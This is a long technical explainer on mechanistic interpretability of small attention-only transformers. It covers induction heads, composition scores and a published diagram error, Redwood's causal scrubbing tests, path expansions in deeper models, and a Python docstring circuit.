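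The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's tokens into the vectors at Alice's positions, so Alice can no longer compute her contribution alone. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that no similarly short message can work for two-layer transformers in general.

For models of practical size, though, the bound is weak. A model with 12 heads, width 768 and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of about 147,000, while the bound for 2,048 tokens is at most about 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that the one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues could solve the task at their own text length.

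Training experiments show that such models fail in practice. Bietti and colleagues generated texts from the letter statistics of Shakespeare's works, except that in each text, each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor, chosen anew for that text. From a trigger's second occurrence on, a model can predict the successor by induction. A two-layer model with one head per layer was over 99% accurate when the triggers were the same in all texts, and 95% accurate when they varied. A one-layer model reached about 55%. These models also had MLP layers, so the missing attention layer accounts for the gap.

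### A second construction that uses positions

A model can also make an induction head with Q-composition, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. In this version, the first-layer head attends from the current token to an earlier occurrence of the same token and retrieves its position. The second-layer head uses that position in its query, shifts it forward by one and attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence.

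In the sequence A B C A, the first-layer head attends from the last A to the first and writes "position 1" into the residual stream. The second-layer head shifts this to position 2, attends to the B there and copies it. If the position vectors consist of sines and cosines, the shift is a rotation, as in a previous-token head.

The tables now look different. The same-token table is the ordinary QK table of the first-layer head. The composed product relates positions instead of tokens:

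p_kᵀ (W_OV^g)ᵀ W_QK^h p_j

It should be largest when *j* = *k* + 1. A researcher who looked only for a same-token table in the K-composition terms would miss this kind of induction head.

This construction needs position information in the residual stream, where an OV matrix can move it. Neither the models of Elhage and colleagues nor models with rotary encoding add position vectors to the stream. *Induction heads*, an illustrated walkthrough of both versions, says that transformers without these vectors still seem able to infer positions. In theory they could use this information to form induction heads by Q-composition, but the walkthrough's author knew of no evidence that any do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports evidence of the second mechanism in GPT-2, which does add position vectors to the stream.

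### Measuring how strongly two heads compose

A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 144 pairs of heads, and each pair can compose in three ways. Elhage and colleagues rank them with a composition score. For K-composition it is

‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score for Q-composition uses the transpose of W_QK^h, and the score for V-composition uses W_OV^h instead of W_QK^h. The researchers used the score to identify the heads that compose in their two-layer model, although their published diagram contained an error.

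The score lies between 0 and 1, but it can reach 1 only if each matrix has rank one, and even perfect composition usually scores far below that. In the toy model, *h* reads exactly the three dimensions that *g* writes, and the K-composition score is 1/√3, or about 0.58. The Q- and V-composition scores are 0. For heads of width 64 that use all their directions equally, a perfect match gives 1/√64, or 0.125.

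Unrelated heads also overlap a little by chance, so the score needs a baseline. Yamagiwa and colleagues show that the squared score is a weighted average of squared cosines. Each cosine compares a direction that *h* reads with a direction that *g* writes, and stronger directions count more. The squared cosine between random directions in 768 dimensions averages 1/768, which gives a score of about 0.036. Elhage and colleagues estimated the baseline by multiplying random matrices of the same shapes, then subtracted it from the score. Some overlap is also hard to avoid. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) notes that the heads in a layer, taken together, are usually as wide as the whole stream, so a fair number of later heads must interact with them.

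A score well above the baseline means that the directions *h* reads most strongly overlap with those *g* writes most strongly. It doesn't show what information passes from *g* to *h*, or whether that information raises or lowers attention. If the toy model's match score were −5 instead of 5, the last A would attend very little to B, but the composition score would still be 0.58. The formula also doesn't include any attention pattern, so a high score can't establish that *g* fetches anything useful on real text. Finally, it weights all stream directions equally, while real stream vectors have larger components along some directions than others.

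Low scores can also mislead. Suppose two heads of width 64 share one direction perfectly and their other 63 directions are at right angles. If all directions are equally strong, the score is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is less than half the random baseline, even though the shared direction could carry something important.

*formalizing composition* describes a tighter denominator for the composition score, which Nick Turner and Jack Strand suggested. It pairs up the singular values of the two matrices in order of size, and with it the toy model scores 1. Yamagiwa and colleagues drop the singular values and measure only how far the two sets of directions overlap. They compared their measure with the composition score on a public two-layer attention-only model. Their measure was high for the two pairs that match the model's strongest induction head with one of its two strongest previous-token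 heads, and low for all other pairs. The composition score was high for only one of those two pairs, and fairly large for many unrelated pairs. Because their measure ignores singular values, it gives a direction that a head hardly uses as much weight as the head's main one.

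## What came from the weights and what from running the model

The account of induction heads in two-layer models rests on five pieces of evidence. Elhage and colleagues computed two of them, the composition scores and the eigenvalues, from the weights alone. The other three required running the model on a paragraph of *Harry Potter*, on repeated random tokens, and with part of its computation removed.

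### The study step by step

The researchers started with the weights and used no text at this step. For each pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head, they computed the three composition scores and subtracted the random baseline. In the model they studied most closely, only K-composition stood out, and only between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads. Most other heads looked like extra skip-trigram heads. This left only a handful of heads to explain, although a software error had distorted the scores.

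The researchers ran the model on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and looked at the attention patterns to see what these heads do. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the source token. When a head has nothing to copy, it often attends to a default token with a very small value vector, and the multiplication hides this attention.

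The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back. The second-layer heads often attended to an earlier copy of the next token, for example inside the repeated names "Dursley" and "Potters". The researchers also computed how much one of these heads raised the logit of the actual next token. They warned that a single paragraph, especially such a well-known one, is weak evidence of how the heads behave in general.

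A harder test used a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times, so knowing which tokens usually follow which doesn't help. The heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current token, as the induction hypothesis predicts. This is strong evidence that they can do induction on arbitrary tokens, but weaker evidence about what they do on ordinary text. *Some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that some heads do more complicated work on natural text and fall back on induction when the tokens are random and there is no other pattern to use.

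The researchers then returned to the weights to test the proposed mechanism. If it is right, an induction head's OV table should copy tokens, and its K-composition table should give high scores to matching tokens. They summarized each table with a single score based on its eigenvalues, as they had done for copying in one-layer models. When they plotted every head by its two scores, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are strongly positive.

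The last experiment concerned the virtual heads, which V-composition creates. None of them looked important on its own, but there are many, and small contributions can add up. To measure their combined effect, the researchers ran the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. An ordinary run records all the attention patterns.
2. The next run uses the recorded patterns but adds no head outputs to the residual stream, so only the direct path reaches the logits. The researchers save what each head would have added.
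3. The next run adds those saved outputs. The logits now include the direct path and every head acting alone, but no virtual heads. The researchers again save what each head computes, and the second-layer heads now receive the first layer's output.
4. The final run adds these newer outputs, which restores the full two-layer model.

The loss differed little between the last two runs, so the virtual heads contributed little even together. Of the heads acting alone, those in the second layer seemed to matter most. The experiment could not show whether Q- and K-composition matter, because the recorded attention patterns already include their effects.

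### Which claims would stand without a run

| Claim | Evidence in the study | Without running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Some second-layer heads use a first-layer head's output in their keys | Composition scores | Stands, after correction of the software error |
| These heads match equal tokens and copy what they attend to, on average | Eigenvalues | Stands |
| The first-layer head attends mainly to the previous token | Attention patterns | Unproven, but the weights might be enough |
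| The second-layer heads attend to the token after an earlier copy | *Harry Potter* and random tokens | Only a prediction |
| Virtual heads hardly reduce the loss | Repeated runs | Falls |
| Second-layer heads matter more than first-layer heads acting alone | Repeated runs | Falls |

One could also look for the previous-token head in the weights. The position term p_iᵀ W_QK p_j gives a score for each pair of positions, which should be highest for the position one step back. One would also have to check that no pair of tokens scores highly enough to override the preference for that position. If both held, the induction pattern would follow from the weights, at least for texts in which nothing else in the second-layer scores outweighs the match.

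The claims about loss came from running the model, because how much a head reduces the loss depends on how often text repeats itself, and no product of weight matrices contains that information.

The eigenvalue result could also be circular, because the researchers picked these heads for their large K-composition and then used the signs of the K-composition term's eigenvalues to confirm their theory. They reply that they selected for size, and that a large product could just as easily have had negative eigenvalues or an even mix of positive and negative ones. The selection also didn't involve the OV tables, whose eigenvalues turned out to be positive too.

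This answers the objection, but the heads' attention patterns had already shown induction, so something in the weights had to produce it. The eigenvalues are evidence that this product of weight matrices does. They don't rule out contributions from other terms, and positive eigenvalues show matching and copying only on average.

### An error in the composition diagram

The published diagram of composition scores was wrong. In a correction, Olah traced the mistake to a library the group had written for multiplying low-rank matrices quickly. Moving a factor from one end of a product to the other is valid when computing eigenvalues, but the library also did it when computing Frobenius norms, where it changes the answer. For example, the column (1, 0) times the row (0, 1) is a two-by-two matrix containing a single 1, while the row times the column is 0. All the eigenvalues are zero in both cases,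 but the first product has norm 1 and the second has norm 0.

For K-composition, the numerator of the score should have been

‖W_Qᵀ W_K W_O W_V‖

where W_Q and W_K belong to the second-layer head and W_O and W_V to the first-layer head. The library instead computed

‖W_K W_O W_V W_Qᵀ‖

or another rearrangement of the same factors. This number is large only if the second head's keys read what the first head writes and its queries read the same directions as the first head's values. An induction head does both, because it compares the current token with a copied one. With the faulty numerator, the toy induction head from the previous section still scores 0.58. If its query matrix read a different block of the stream, the correct score would remain 0.58, but the faulty one would drop to 0.

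The error therefore hid other kinds of composition and made the induction heads stand out more clearly than they should have. The corrected diagram still shows strong K-composition with the previous-token head, but it shows more composition elsewhere too. Two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Before publishing the correction, Olah had already acknowledged that the bug had led the group to misunderstand the induction heads it was studying.

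A calculation from weights has no sampling error, so a wrong formula gives the same wrong number every time, and collecting more text doesn't help. The wrong result here was also easy to believe because it supported a simple explanation. Running the model didn't expose the mistake either. The attention patterns looked right because the heads were doing induction, and the repeated runs tested only V-composition. Multiplying out a small example in full would have caught the bug. Cutting off every input to the keys except the previous-token head's output would probably have revealed the missing composition.

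### Redwood's test of the mechanism

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a general way to run such experiments. A hypothesis about a network implies that some of the network's internal vectors are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that a component computes only whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Its output for (8, 0, 4) should work just as well when the input is (5, 6, 7). If the hypothesis is that a component is irrelevant, its output for any input should work. The method makes as many random swaps as the hypothesis permits and measures how much the model's performance drops.

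Setting a component's output to zero or to its average can put later layers in a state that never normally occurs. Swapping in the component's output from another text uses a value it really produces, but that value carries no information about the current text.

The researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from attention patterns, so the experiment tested the proposed mechanism, not a reading of the weights. They measured the loss on web text, only after tokens for which induction tends to predict better than bigram statistics. The normal loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text instead. They scored each hypothesis by the percentage of this 0.053 difference it recovered, with 0% corresponding to the loss with unrelated text and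 100% to the original model's loss.

The simplest hypothesis is that the induction heads use only the minimal induction mechanism. This model's tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", the induction head's query should depend only on the embedding of "urs". At the earlier "ley", the key should depend only on what the previous-token head copied from "urs", and the value only on the embedding of "ley". In the test of this hypothesis, everything else reaching the induction heads came from another text.

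The table gives the share of the loss gap each hypothesis recovered, first with only one of the three inputs restricted and then with all three restricted together.

| Information from the real text | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal mechanism | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
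| Four first-layer heads left intact, for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Last three tokens, with three heads treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The minimal mechanism recovered only 35% of the gap, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. In every row, the joint figure is within two percentage points of the product of the separate ones (0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is about 0.36). The errors seem to compound, so an explanation that looks fairly good for each input taken separately can be poor overall.

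The first refinement allows for first-layer heads that partly attend to the current token. If such a head *g* gives it an average weight of a_g, the stream contains roughly

(I + Σ_g a_g W_OV^g) x

instead of the plain embedding x. The induction heads can learn to work with this altered version. To include only the average effect, the researchers took the first-layer attention patterns from another text. The next refinement lets queries and keys use the last three tokens, so that the head can match "D urs" and not just "urs".

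Borrowed attention patterns caused a further problem. Some first-layer heads attend from " Democratic" to every earlier " Democratic". Because all the copies have the same embedding, the output is the same as if the head attended only to the current token. In another text the copies are in different places, so the borrowed pattern picks out the wrong tokens. Leaving three such heads and the previous-token head intact raised recovery to 91%, but this hypothesis hardly restricts what the four heads do. The researchers preferred the more specific claim that the three heads act as though they always attend to the current token, which recovered 86%. Adding a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as skipping the apostrophe in "I've", raised this to 89%.

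These percentages don't measure how much of the mechanism a hypothesis explains, because swapped information can mislead a head as well as deprive it of something useful, and a bad enough hypothesis can recover less than 0%. They also depend on which tokens the researchers include, and are lower when they include all of them. *Some common confusion about induction heads* considers the minimal mechanism the best short description of these heads, but leaves open whether it is mostly right with details missing or only a small part of what they do. Redwood Research says that the method can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis, and that later arguments may overturn a hypothesis that passes.

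Olah said the refinements were not surprising. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" had presented the previous-token mechanism as the minimal way to make an induction head and mentioned matching on longer sequences. When Redwood described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the follow-up paper on induction heads, their guesses at the result were roughly right. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* later found that larger models also have some heads that copy the meanings of whole words.

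Olah also distinguished a head that is described imprecisely from one that does several unrelated things. Someone might call a neuron a golden retriever detector and then discover that it responds to floppy ears on many breeds. The description would be wrong, but the neuron would still detect one thing. From an informal look at many random texts, Olah thought most induction heads mainly do induction. Shlegeris agreed that the Redwood results didn't settle whether they do.

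Olah's reply is fair to the general theory. But the 2021 paper also said that small two-layer models often have very simple composition, and the corrected diagram shows that this description was too simple for the paper's main example.

### Can the tables replace testing?

The case for relying on the tables instead of behavioural tests has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The weights fix what the model computes on every input.
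2. The path expansion is an exact rewriting of that computation.
3. The tables in the expansion start and end in tokens, which have known meanings.
4. People can summarize the tables correctly.
5. The summary therefore describes the model on inputs that nobody has tested.

A model's weights determine the probabilities it gives after a particular text, but its behaviour in use depends on more than its weights. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, treat conversation as a language model's environment. They point out that the model's behaviour can vary with the prompt, the system instructions, the available tools and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. When a model uses a search engine, for example, its next input includes results that its weights don't determine. This matters a lot for an agent but hardly at all for a two-layer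 model that only scores the next token.

The expansion is exact once we know the attention patterns and the divisors in layer normalisation, both of which change with the text. Second-layer attention patterns also depend on first-layer ones. The formula therefore holds for every text, but we have to recalculate its coefficients each time. We also can't work out which terms to ignore just from knowing that the expansion is exact. Elhage and colleagues note that layer normalisation makes it hard to compare paths that pass through different layers.

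The tables relate tokens to tokens, although some terms relate positions instead. Using a K-composition table also requires knowing where the first-layer head attends. This is easy for a previous-token head, but in Redwood's model one first-layer head attends from " GOP" to " Democratic" and " Party" wherever they occur, so the column that applies depends on the text.

The weakest premise is that people can summarize the tables correctly. The path expansion of Redwood's model contains all the terms that the minimal mechanism left out, so they were lost in the summary. The faulty diagram shows that a summary can also be wrong before anyone interprets it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the more basic difficulty that parameters and attention heads often don't correspond neatly to functional roles. Researchers then have to choose a level of description, and experiments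 alone may not expose their assumptions about what makes an explanation good.

**A simplified account may not cover untested inputs, though an exact one does.** *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) compared small transformers with simplified versions of them. It consistently found cases in which the simplified version matched the original well on familiar kinds of input but less well on systematically different ones. The experiments simplified only one component at a time, and the errors might be larger for a whole circuit.

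This could happen to an induction head. Suppose that a match scores 5, but one rare token scores 12 from every destination. A summary that omits the rare token is accurate until that token appears. The token then gets e^12/(e^12 + e^5), or more than 99.9%, of the attention that it shares with the match. Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem, but someone reading the weights could find it by searching for the largest QK entries.

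The argument therefore works for the complete computation, and for summaries with a proved bound on everything they omit, like those for the models that find the largest number in a list. The conclusion is too strong for an ordinary verbal summary. We can use such a summary to predict what the model will do on untested inputs, but some of those predictions still need testing. Running the model on repeated random tokens was one such test.

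### Whether understanding needs the data distribution

Shlegeris concluded more broadly from the exclusive-or example that models' internals are closely tied to facts about their training inputs, so he was generally sceptical of attempts to understand models without reference to those inputs. His hypothetical head, for example, suggests related nouns in news articles but switches off in Python files. To see why Python keywords get a high score, we need to know that the two kinds of text call for different predictions. Shlegeris thought researchers should accept this dependence and work out how to use interpretability despite it. Nanda agreed with the underlying point but was unsure how much it would matter in practice.

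Olah agreed that researchers should use data, just as someone reverse-engineering an ordinary program would want to watch it run. But his main concern was whether models will be safe on inputs unlike those they were trained on. An explanation that holds only for a narrow set of texts could fail on those inputs, and this worried him more than an incomplete explanation that applies everywhere.

He had seen such a failure himself in Anthropic's early days, when he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He soon had a partial explanation, but it failed when he went back to the full range of training text, where the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things. Olah said he might even prefer training a small model on a narrow task to studying a large model on a narrow slice of its inputs. With the small model, one can at least check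 an explanation against everything it was trained on. A researcher at Redwood mostly agreed.

Olah explained what he wanted by returning to the comparison with proteins. A table of binding affinities applies to any mixture. A list of which proteins block which others in practice is easier to use, but it may fail when a new protein is added. One can work out the list from the affinities and the proteins present, but can't recover the affinities from the list alone. Similarly, one could combine a general account of a model with a particular set of texts to find out which parts of the model matter for those texts.

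Olah granted that some judgements, such as calling "keep ... in bay" a bug, need the data or a known task. An analysis tied to the training text might separate useful entries from accidental ones automatically. It might also leave out errors that other heads usually cancel, which would make the explanation simpler but less reliable on other text.

The two positions are compatible on the tables. Computing a QK entry requires no data, but explaining why training produced it, or deciding whether it is important enough to mention, generally does. In practice, the positions differ on which mistake to risk. A general account may mostly describe cases that never arise, while an account fitted to familiar text may omit the case that matters.

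Very little of this bears on whether a system has goals. An induction head matches and copies tokens, and saying that it "wants" to continue a repetition gives us no further predictions. For larger models, Friedman and Duede argue that even perfect access to the internals may be neither necessary nor sufficient to establish desires, and that researchers need to observe behaviour across many contexts. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that in a maze without cheese, a mouse looking for cheese may be indistinguishable from one wandering at random. They add that neither behaviour nor internal measurements easily separate the goal of winning a tennis match from that of winning it by a certain margin, and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Weight analysis could still help to test a specific claim, for example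 by predicting what a model would do in an untried situation, but researchers would first have to decide what would count as pursuing the goal.

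## What more layers do to the method, even without MLPs

The path expansion stays exact however many attention layers a model has, but the number of terms grows very quickly. Suppose we freeze every attention pattern. At each layer, a route can pass through one of the H heads or stay in the residual stream, which makes 1 + H options. A model with L layers therefore has

(1 + H)^L

routes from the input tokens to the logits. With 12 heads per layer, two layers give 169 routes, four give 28,561 and twelve give about 2.3 × 10^13.

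Attention scores have even more terms, because the query and the key each come from a stream vector that is a sum over routes. Each attention score in a head with *m* layers below it has (1 + H)^(2*m*) terms, which is 169 in the second layer, 28,561 in the third and about 3.2 × 10^24 in the twelfth.

All the information in these terms is already in the weights. A twelve-layer model has only 144 OV matrices, and every route multiplies some of them together. But each route has its own table of 2.5 billion entries. We can compute any entry, but we can't read them all, so we need to know which routes to ignore.

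### When most routes can be ignored

Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of single heads grows linearly with depth, the number of routes through two heads quadratically, and the number of routes through three cubically. Whether the longer routes matter depends on how much each head shrinks what passes through it.

Our example is a made-up model with 12 layers of 12 heads, in which every head attends fully to one token. Each head multiplies the length of the vector it reads by 0.1 and writes the result in a direction unrelated to all the others. The squared lengths of unrelated vectors add up, so we can estimate the combined size of all routes that use a given number of heads. The table also gives estimates for heads that multiply lengths by 0.03.

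| Heads on the route | Number of routes | Combined squared length at 0.1 | Combined squared length at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 144 | 1.44 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 9,504 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 380,160 | 0.38 | 0.0003 |
| 4 to 12 | 2.3 × 10^13 | 0.13 | less than 0.00001 |

At 0.1, a two-head route contributes only a hundredth as much as a single head, but all the two-head routes together contribute two thirds as much as all the single heads. At 0.03, we could drop everything beyond single heads. So we can't ignore all the long routes just because each one is tiny. The directions in a trained model are also related, so a few routes may be far larger than this estimate.

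Long routes also tend to blur information, because each head averages over positions. If twelve heads in a row each give 0.9 of their attention to the intended token, the intended chain keeps only 0.9^12, or 28%, of the weight. *Attention is Not All You Need* (Dong et al., 2021), which developed the earlier path decomposition, shows an extreme case. In a network of pure attention, with no residual connections or MLPs, the output loses rank doubly exponentially with depth, so the vectors at different positions quickly become alike. Residual connections counteract this by letting information skip layers.

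The repeated runs described in the previous section can measure how much the routes of each length reduce the loss. Two-head routes hardly mattered in the two-layer model, but Elhage and colleagues thought they might matter much more in larger ones. An ordinary head can move 64 numbers at a time, more than are needed to convey that a text is in the past tense. Virtual heads are plentiful and might carry small pieces of information like this.

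Long terms in the attention scores may matter even if long routes to the logits are negligible. In the toy induction head, for example, the virtual head's table is zero everywhere, but the K-composition term does all the matching.

### Why later attention patterns don't fit in a token table

Leaving position aside, the score for a pair of tokens is the same in every text in the first layer, but not in the second. In the toy induction model, the last A gives B a score of 5 in the text A B C A but 0 in A C B A, because B comes just after A in the first text and just after C in the second.

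The first-layer head always attends one position back, so we could repair this table by adding the token before the source as a third index. But if where a first-layer head attends depends on content, no fixed number of extra indices is enough, because its softmax includes every token so far.

For example, suppose a first-layer head at some source position gives the word "keep" a score of 2 and every other word a score of 0. With three other words, "keep" gets 0.71 of the attention. With thirty, it gets 0.20. Suppose a second-layer head scores this position at 8 times the attention weight on "keep", and scores a rival position at 4. The first position then scores 5.7 in the short text and 1.6 in the long one, so its share of the attention that the two positions receive falls from 84% to 8%. The 27 extra words have nothing to do with "keep", and no table entry has changed, but the second-layer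 head now favors the rival position. A third-layer head's input depends on patterns like this one, and the same is true of each later layer.

Jermyn and colleagues saw explaining why models attend where they do as the main remaining problem in understanding attention. They trained encoders to turn a head's queries and keys into paired features, so that only matching pairs contribute to the attention score. With the simplest kind of feature, they struggled to reproduce the real attention patterns closely without using too many features at once. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some went beyond token matching, such as induction on surnames or on syllables in words that start with C or K. The method does not work from weights alone, because the encoders learn from queries and keys recorded while the model runs.

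### Layer normalisation makes routes hard to compare

Dividing by the standard deviation is the one step of layer normalisation that we can't fold into neighbouring matrices. It only multiplies each path by a number, so the path expansion still holds, but that number depends on the text and the layer.

Suppose a first-layer head's OV table has an entry of 6 for some source and output token, and a second-layer head's table has an entry of 4 for the same pair. We can fold the first layer's divisor into the embedding, as in a one-layer model, but the second layer's divisor depends on what the first layer has written. The second head's entry is effectively 8 if that divisor is 0.5, and effectively 2 if the divisor is 2, so the weights alone don't determine which head has the stronger effect. Two heads in the same layer that read from the same position share a divisor, so their entries remain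 comparable.

Attention scores have the same problem. The divisor at the destination scales all its scores equally, which makes the attention pattern sharper or flatter. The divisors at the sources can change the order of the scores. For example, raw scores of 6 and 5 become 3 and 5 if the divisors are 2 and 1.

Elhage and colleagues suggested training models with batch normalisation instead. After training, batch normalisation divides by fixed estimates, so we can fold it completely into the weights. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) instead removes the normalisation step from finished models by fine-tuning them, in models up to the size of GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters). We can then directly compare routes through different layers, but fine-tuning changes the weights, so what we read from them describes the modified model and may not hold for the original.

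### Biases and rotary encoding

In a head with biases, the query is W_Q x_i + b_Q and the key is W_K x_j + b_K, so the score has four terms:

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

The second and fourth terms are the same for every source, so they cancel in the softmax. The third raises or lowers each source's attention score by the same amount for every destination, and W_QK doesn't contain it.

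Rotary encoding puts its rotation between the query and key matrices:

x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(i−j) W_K x_j

There is now a different product for every distance, up to 2,048 in a text of 2,048 tokens. If a pair of coordinates turns by 60 degrees per token, and a query and key have a dot product of 1 at distance zero, their score is 0.5 at distance one and −1 at distance three. The score for the same two tokens can therefore be positive or negative, depending on how far apart they are.

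Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, restore a single matrix by moving these complications into the stream vectors. If W_Q has full rank, there is a vector *c* for which W_Q c = b_Q, so adding *c* to the stream vector has the same effect as the bias. There is also a matrix M_i for which W_Q M_i = R_i W_Q, so applying M_i to the stream vector has the same effect as rotating the query. The keys work the same way. The researchers checked that the query and key matrices of GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B are well enough conditioned for this to be accurate.

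The scores are exact, and a researcher needs to analyse only one matrix per head instead of one per distance. However, the transformed vectors now depend on position. The vector for "cat" at position 3 differs from the one at position 4, so there is still no single token-by-token table.

### A circuit for Python docstrings

In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak studied a four-layer attention-only transformer that Neel Nanda had trained on ordinary text and Python code. They searched the code for predictions where this model did much better than a similar three-layer model, and chose docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write at the top of a function. In their example, a function takes the arguments `load`, `size`, `files` and `last`. Each docstring line starts with `:param` and an argument name, so after the lines for `load` and `size`, the next name should be `files`. The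 model predicted the correct name about 75% of the time.

A model could solve this by counting lines, or by ruling out the names it has already used. To isolate a third method, the researchers added extra arguments to the definition so that these shortcuts would give wrong answers. The model then chose correctly in 56% of cases, compared with 17% for guessing.

The method is to find which argument follows `size` in the definition. In the names below, the first number is the layer, counting from 0:

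1. In the definition, head 1.4 copies information about `size` to the comma after it, and head 2.0 copies it from the comma to `files`. The vector at `files` now contains a record that `size` came before.
2. In the docstring, head 1.4 works as an induction head. At the latest `param`, it attends to the `size` that followed the previous `param`, and copies information about it. Head 0.2 seems to supply the necessary previous-token record.
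3. Heads 3.0 and 3.6 use this information to attend from the latest `param` to `files` in the definition, and copy the name to the output.

In the last step, both the query and the key depend on the output of earlier heads, and the record at `files` was moved there by two heads in succession. The ordinary QK tables of heads 3.0 and 3.6 include neither this dependence nor the two-head path.

Heimersheim and Janiak found the circuit almost entirely by running the model. Their main tool was activation patching, which replaces one internal vector with the vector from a run on a different prompt. In one experiment, the other prompt had random words instead of the first two argument names in the definition. If replacing a head's output reduced the model's preference for the right answer, that output carried information about those names. They first patched the residual stream to learn when information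 moved between positions, then patched individual heads to find which ones moved it. They averaged over 50 prompts and also looked at attention patterns. They even used patching for their composition score, which measured how much a later head's output changed when it received an earlier head's output from the other prompt.

The direction of patching matters. If the model needs two heads together to produce an answer, putting one head's correct output into a run on the altered prompt won't restore the answer, but putting one head's wrong output into a normal run will destroy it. If either head is enough, one correct output will restore the answer and one wrong output won't destroy it. The researchers ran nearly all their experiments in both directions.

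To test the whole circuit, they patched every head outside it:

| Heads left working | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| The five heads above, plus 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2 | 42% |
| Also head 1.0 | 48% |
| Also heads 0.1 and 2.3 | 58% |
| All except 0.0 and 2.2 | 72% |

The eight-head circuit accounts for much of the behaviour. However, the last row shows that two heads make the full model worse at this task, so a circuit without them could exceed the full model's 56%.

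Two of the findings would have been hard to predict from token tables. The first is that head 1.4 uses position information from head 0.4 to attend to `size` and not to `load`, though both follow a `param`. Head 0.4's attention scores are nearly constant. A head with constant scores gives each of *n* tokens a weight of 1/*n*, so its attention to the start marker shrinks as the text goes on, and the amount it copies from there indicates position. This information comes only from the rule that a position can't attend to later ones. Swapping head 0.4's attention patterns at the two names made head 1.4 attend to `load` instead of `size`. The researchers had expected head 1.4 to use the position vectors, but swapping those barely changed its attention.

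The second finding is that head 1.4 behaves in two ways. After a comma it attends mostly to the last few tokens, and after `param` it does induction. The current token doesn't fully determine the behaviour, because a comma after an equals sign also seemed to trigger induction. In a follow-up, the researchers classified about 5 million rows of the head's attention patterns, from 5,000 prompts in the training distribution, and found many more behaviours that helped the model's predictions.

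### One job spread over several heads

A head can do several jobs, or share a job with other heads. The simplest case of sharing is two heads with identical attention patterns. If A is the pattern and X and Y are the heads' OV tables, their joint contribution depends only on A and X + Y. Adding any table Z to X and subtracting it from Y doesn't change the model's output, as long as both tables stay within the rank limit. So a large entry in one table may only be cancelling a large entry in the other. Reading X + Y instead of the separate tables avoids this problem, but only when the heads have the same pattern.

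After its experiment with skip-trigrams like "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay", Anthropic called such sharing attention-head superposition and warned against studying a single head in isolation. The name comes from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Two months later, Anthropic had found that two heads can represent these skip-trigrams without error. It was no longer certain that the name fitted, because the model might have been using an algorithm that the researchers hadn't thought of.

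Greenspan and Wynroe built a different example. Their one-layer model receives two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, among irrelevant ones, and must identify the pair. There are ten possible pairs, because order doesn't matter and a number can occur twice. The model has two heads, each of width 5. One attends to whichever signal number comes first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other uses the order 1, 4, 3, 2.

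Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it supports the pairs 3-1, 3-3 and 3-4. The second head attends to 4, which rules out 1, so it supports 4-2, 4-3 and 4-4. Only the correct pair, 3 and 4, gets support from both heads. So each head's output depends on tokens it doesn't attend to, much like the competition in one-layer models.

A critic replied that one head could do the same task. It attends equally to both numbers, and each number adds 2 to the score of every pair that contains it, or 3 if the pair contains it twice. For 3 and 4, with half the attention on each, the pair 3-4 gets 2, while 3-3 and 4-4 get 1.5 and no other pair gets more than 1. This takes a head of width 4, so a single head of width 5 was more than wide enough. In the critic's view, the model had split one task between two heads, but its heads were not doing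 more tasks than their width allowed. One of the researchers largely agreed, but noted that two heads of width 1 could also solve the task, and that the critic's simple solution isn't available at that width.

In the closest analogy to feature superposition, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) trained a two-head model to imitate the combined output of five made-up attention features, each with its own attention patterns and OV weights. The model learned a single set of mixing weights, which it used to combine both the five patterns and the five sets of OV weights. The features arranged themselves in a geometry strikingly like that of ordinary features in superposition, but only when the OV weights were sparse (mostly zero). Five features can't each have their own head in a two-head model, so the earlier objection doesn't apply. But the model was given the five attention patterns, so the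 experiment doesn't show that query and key weights would learn to produce such mixtures.

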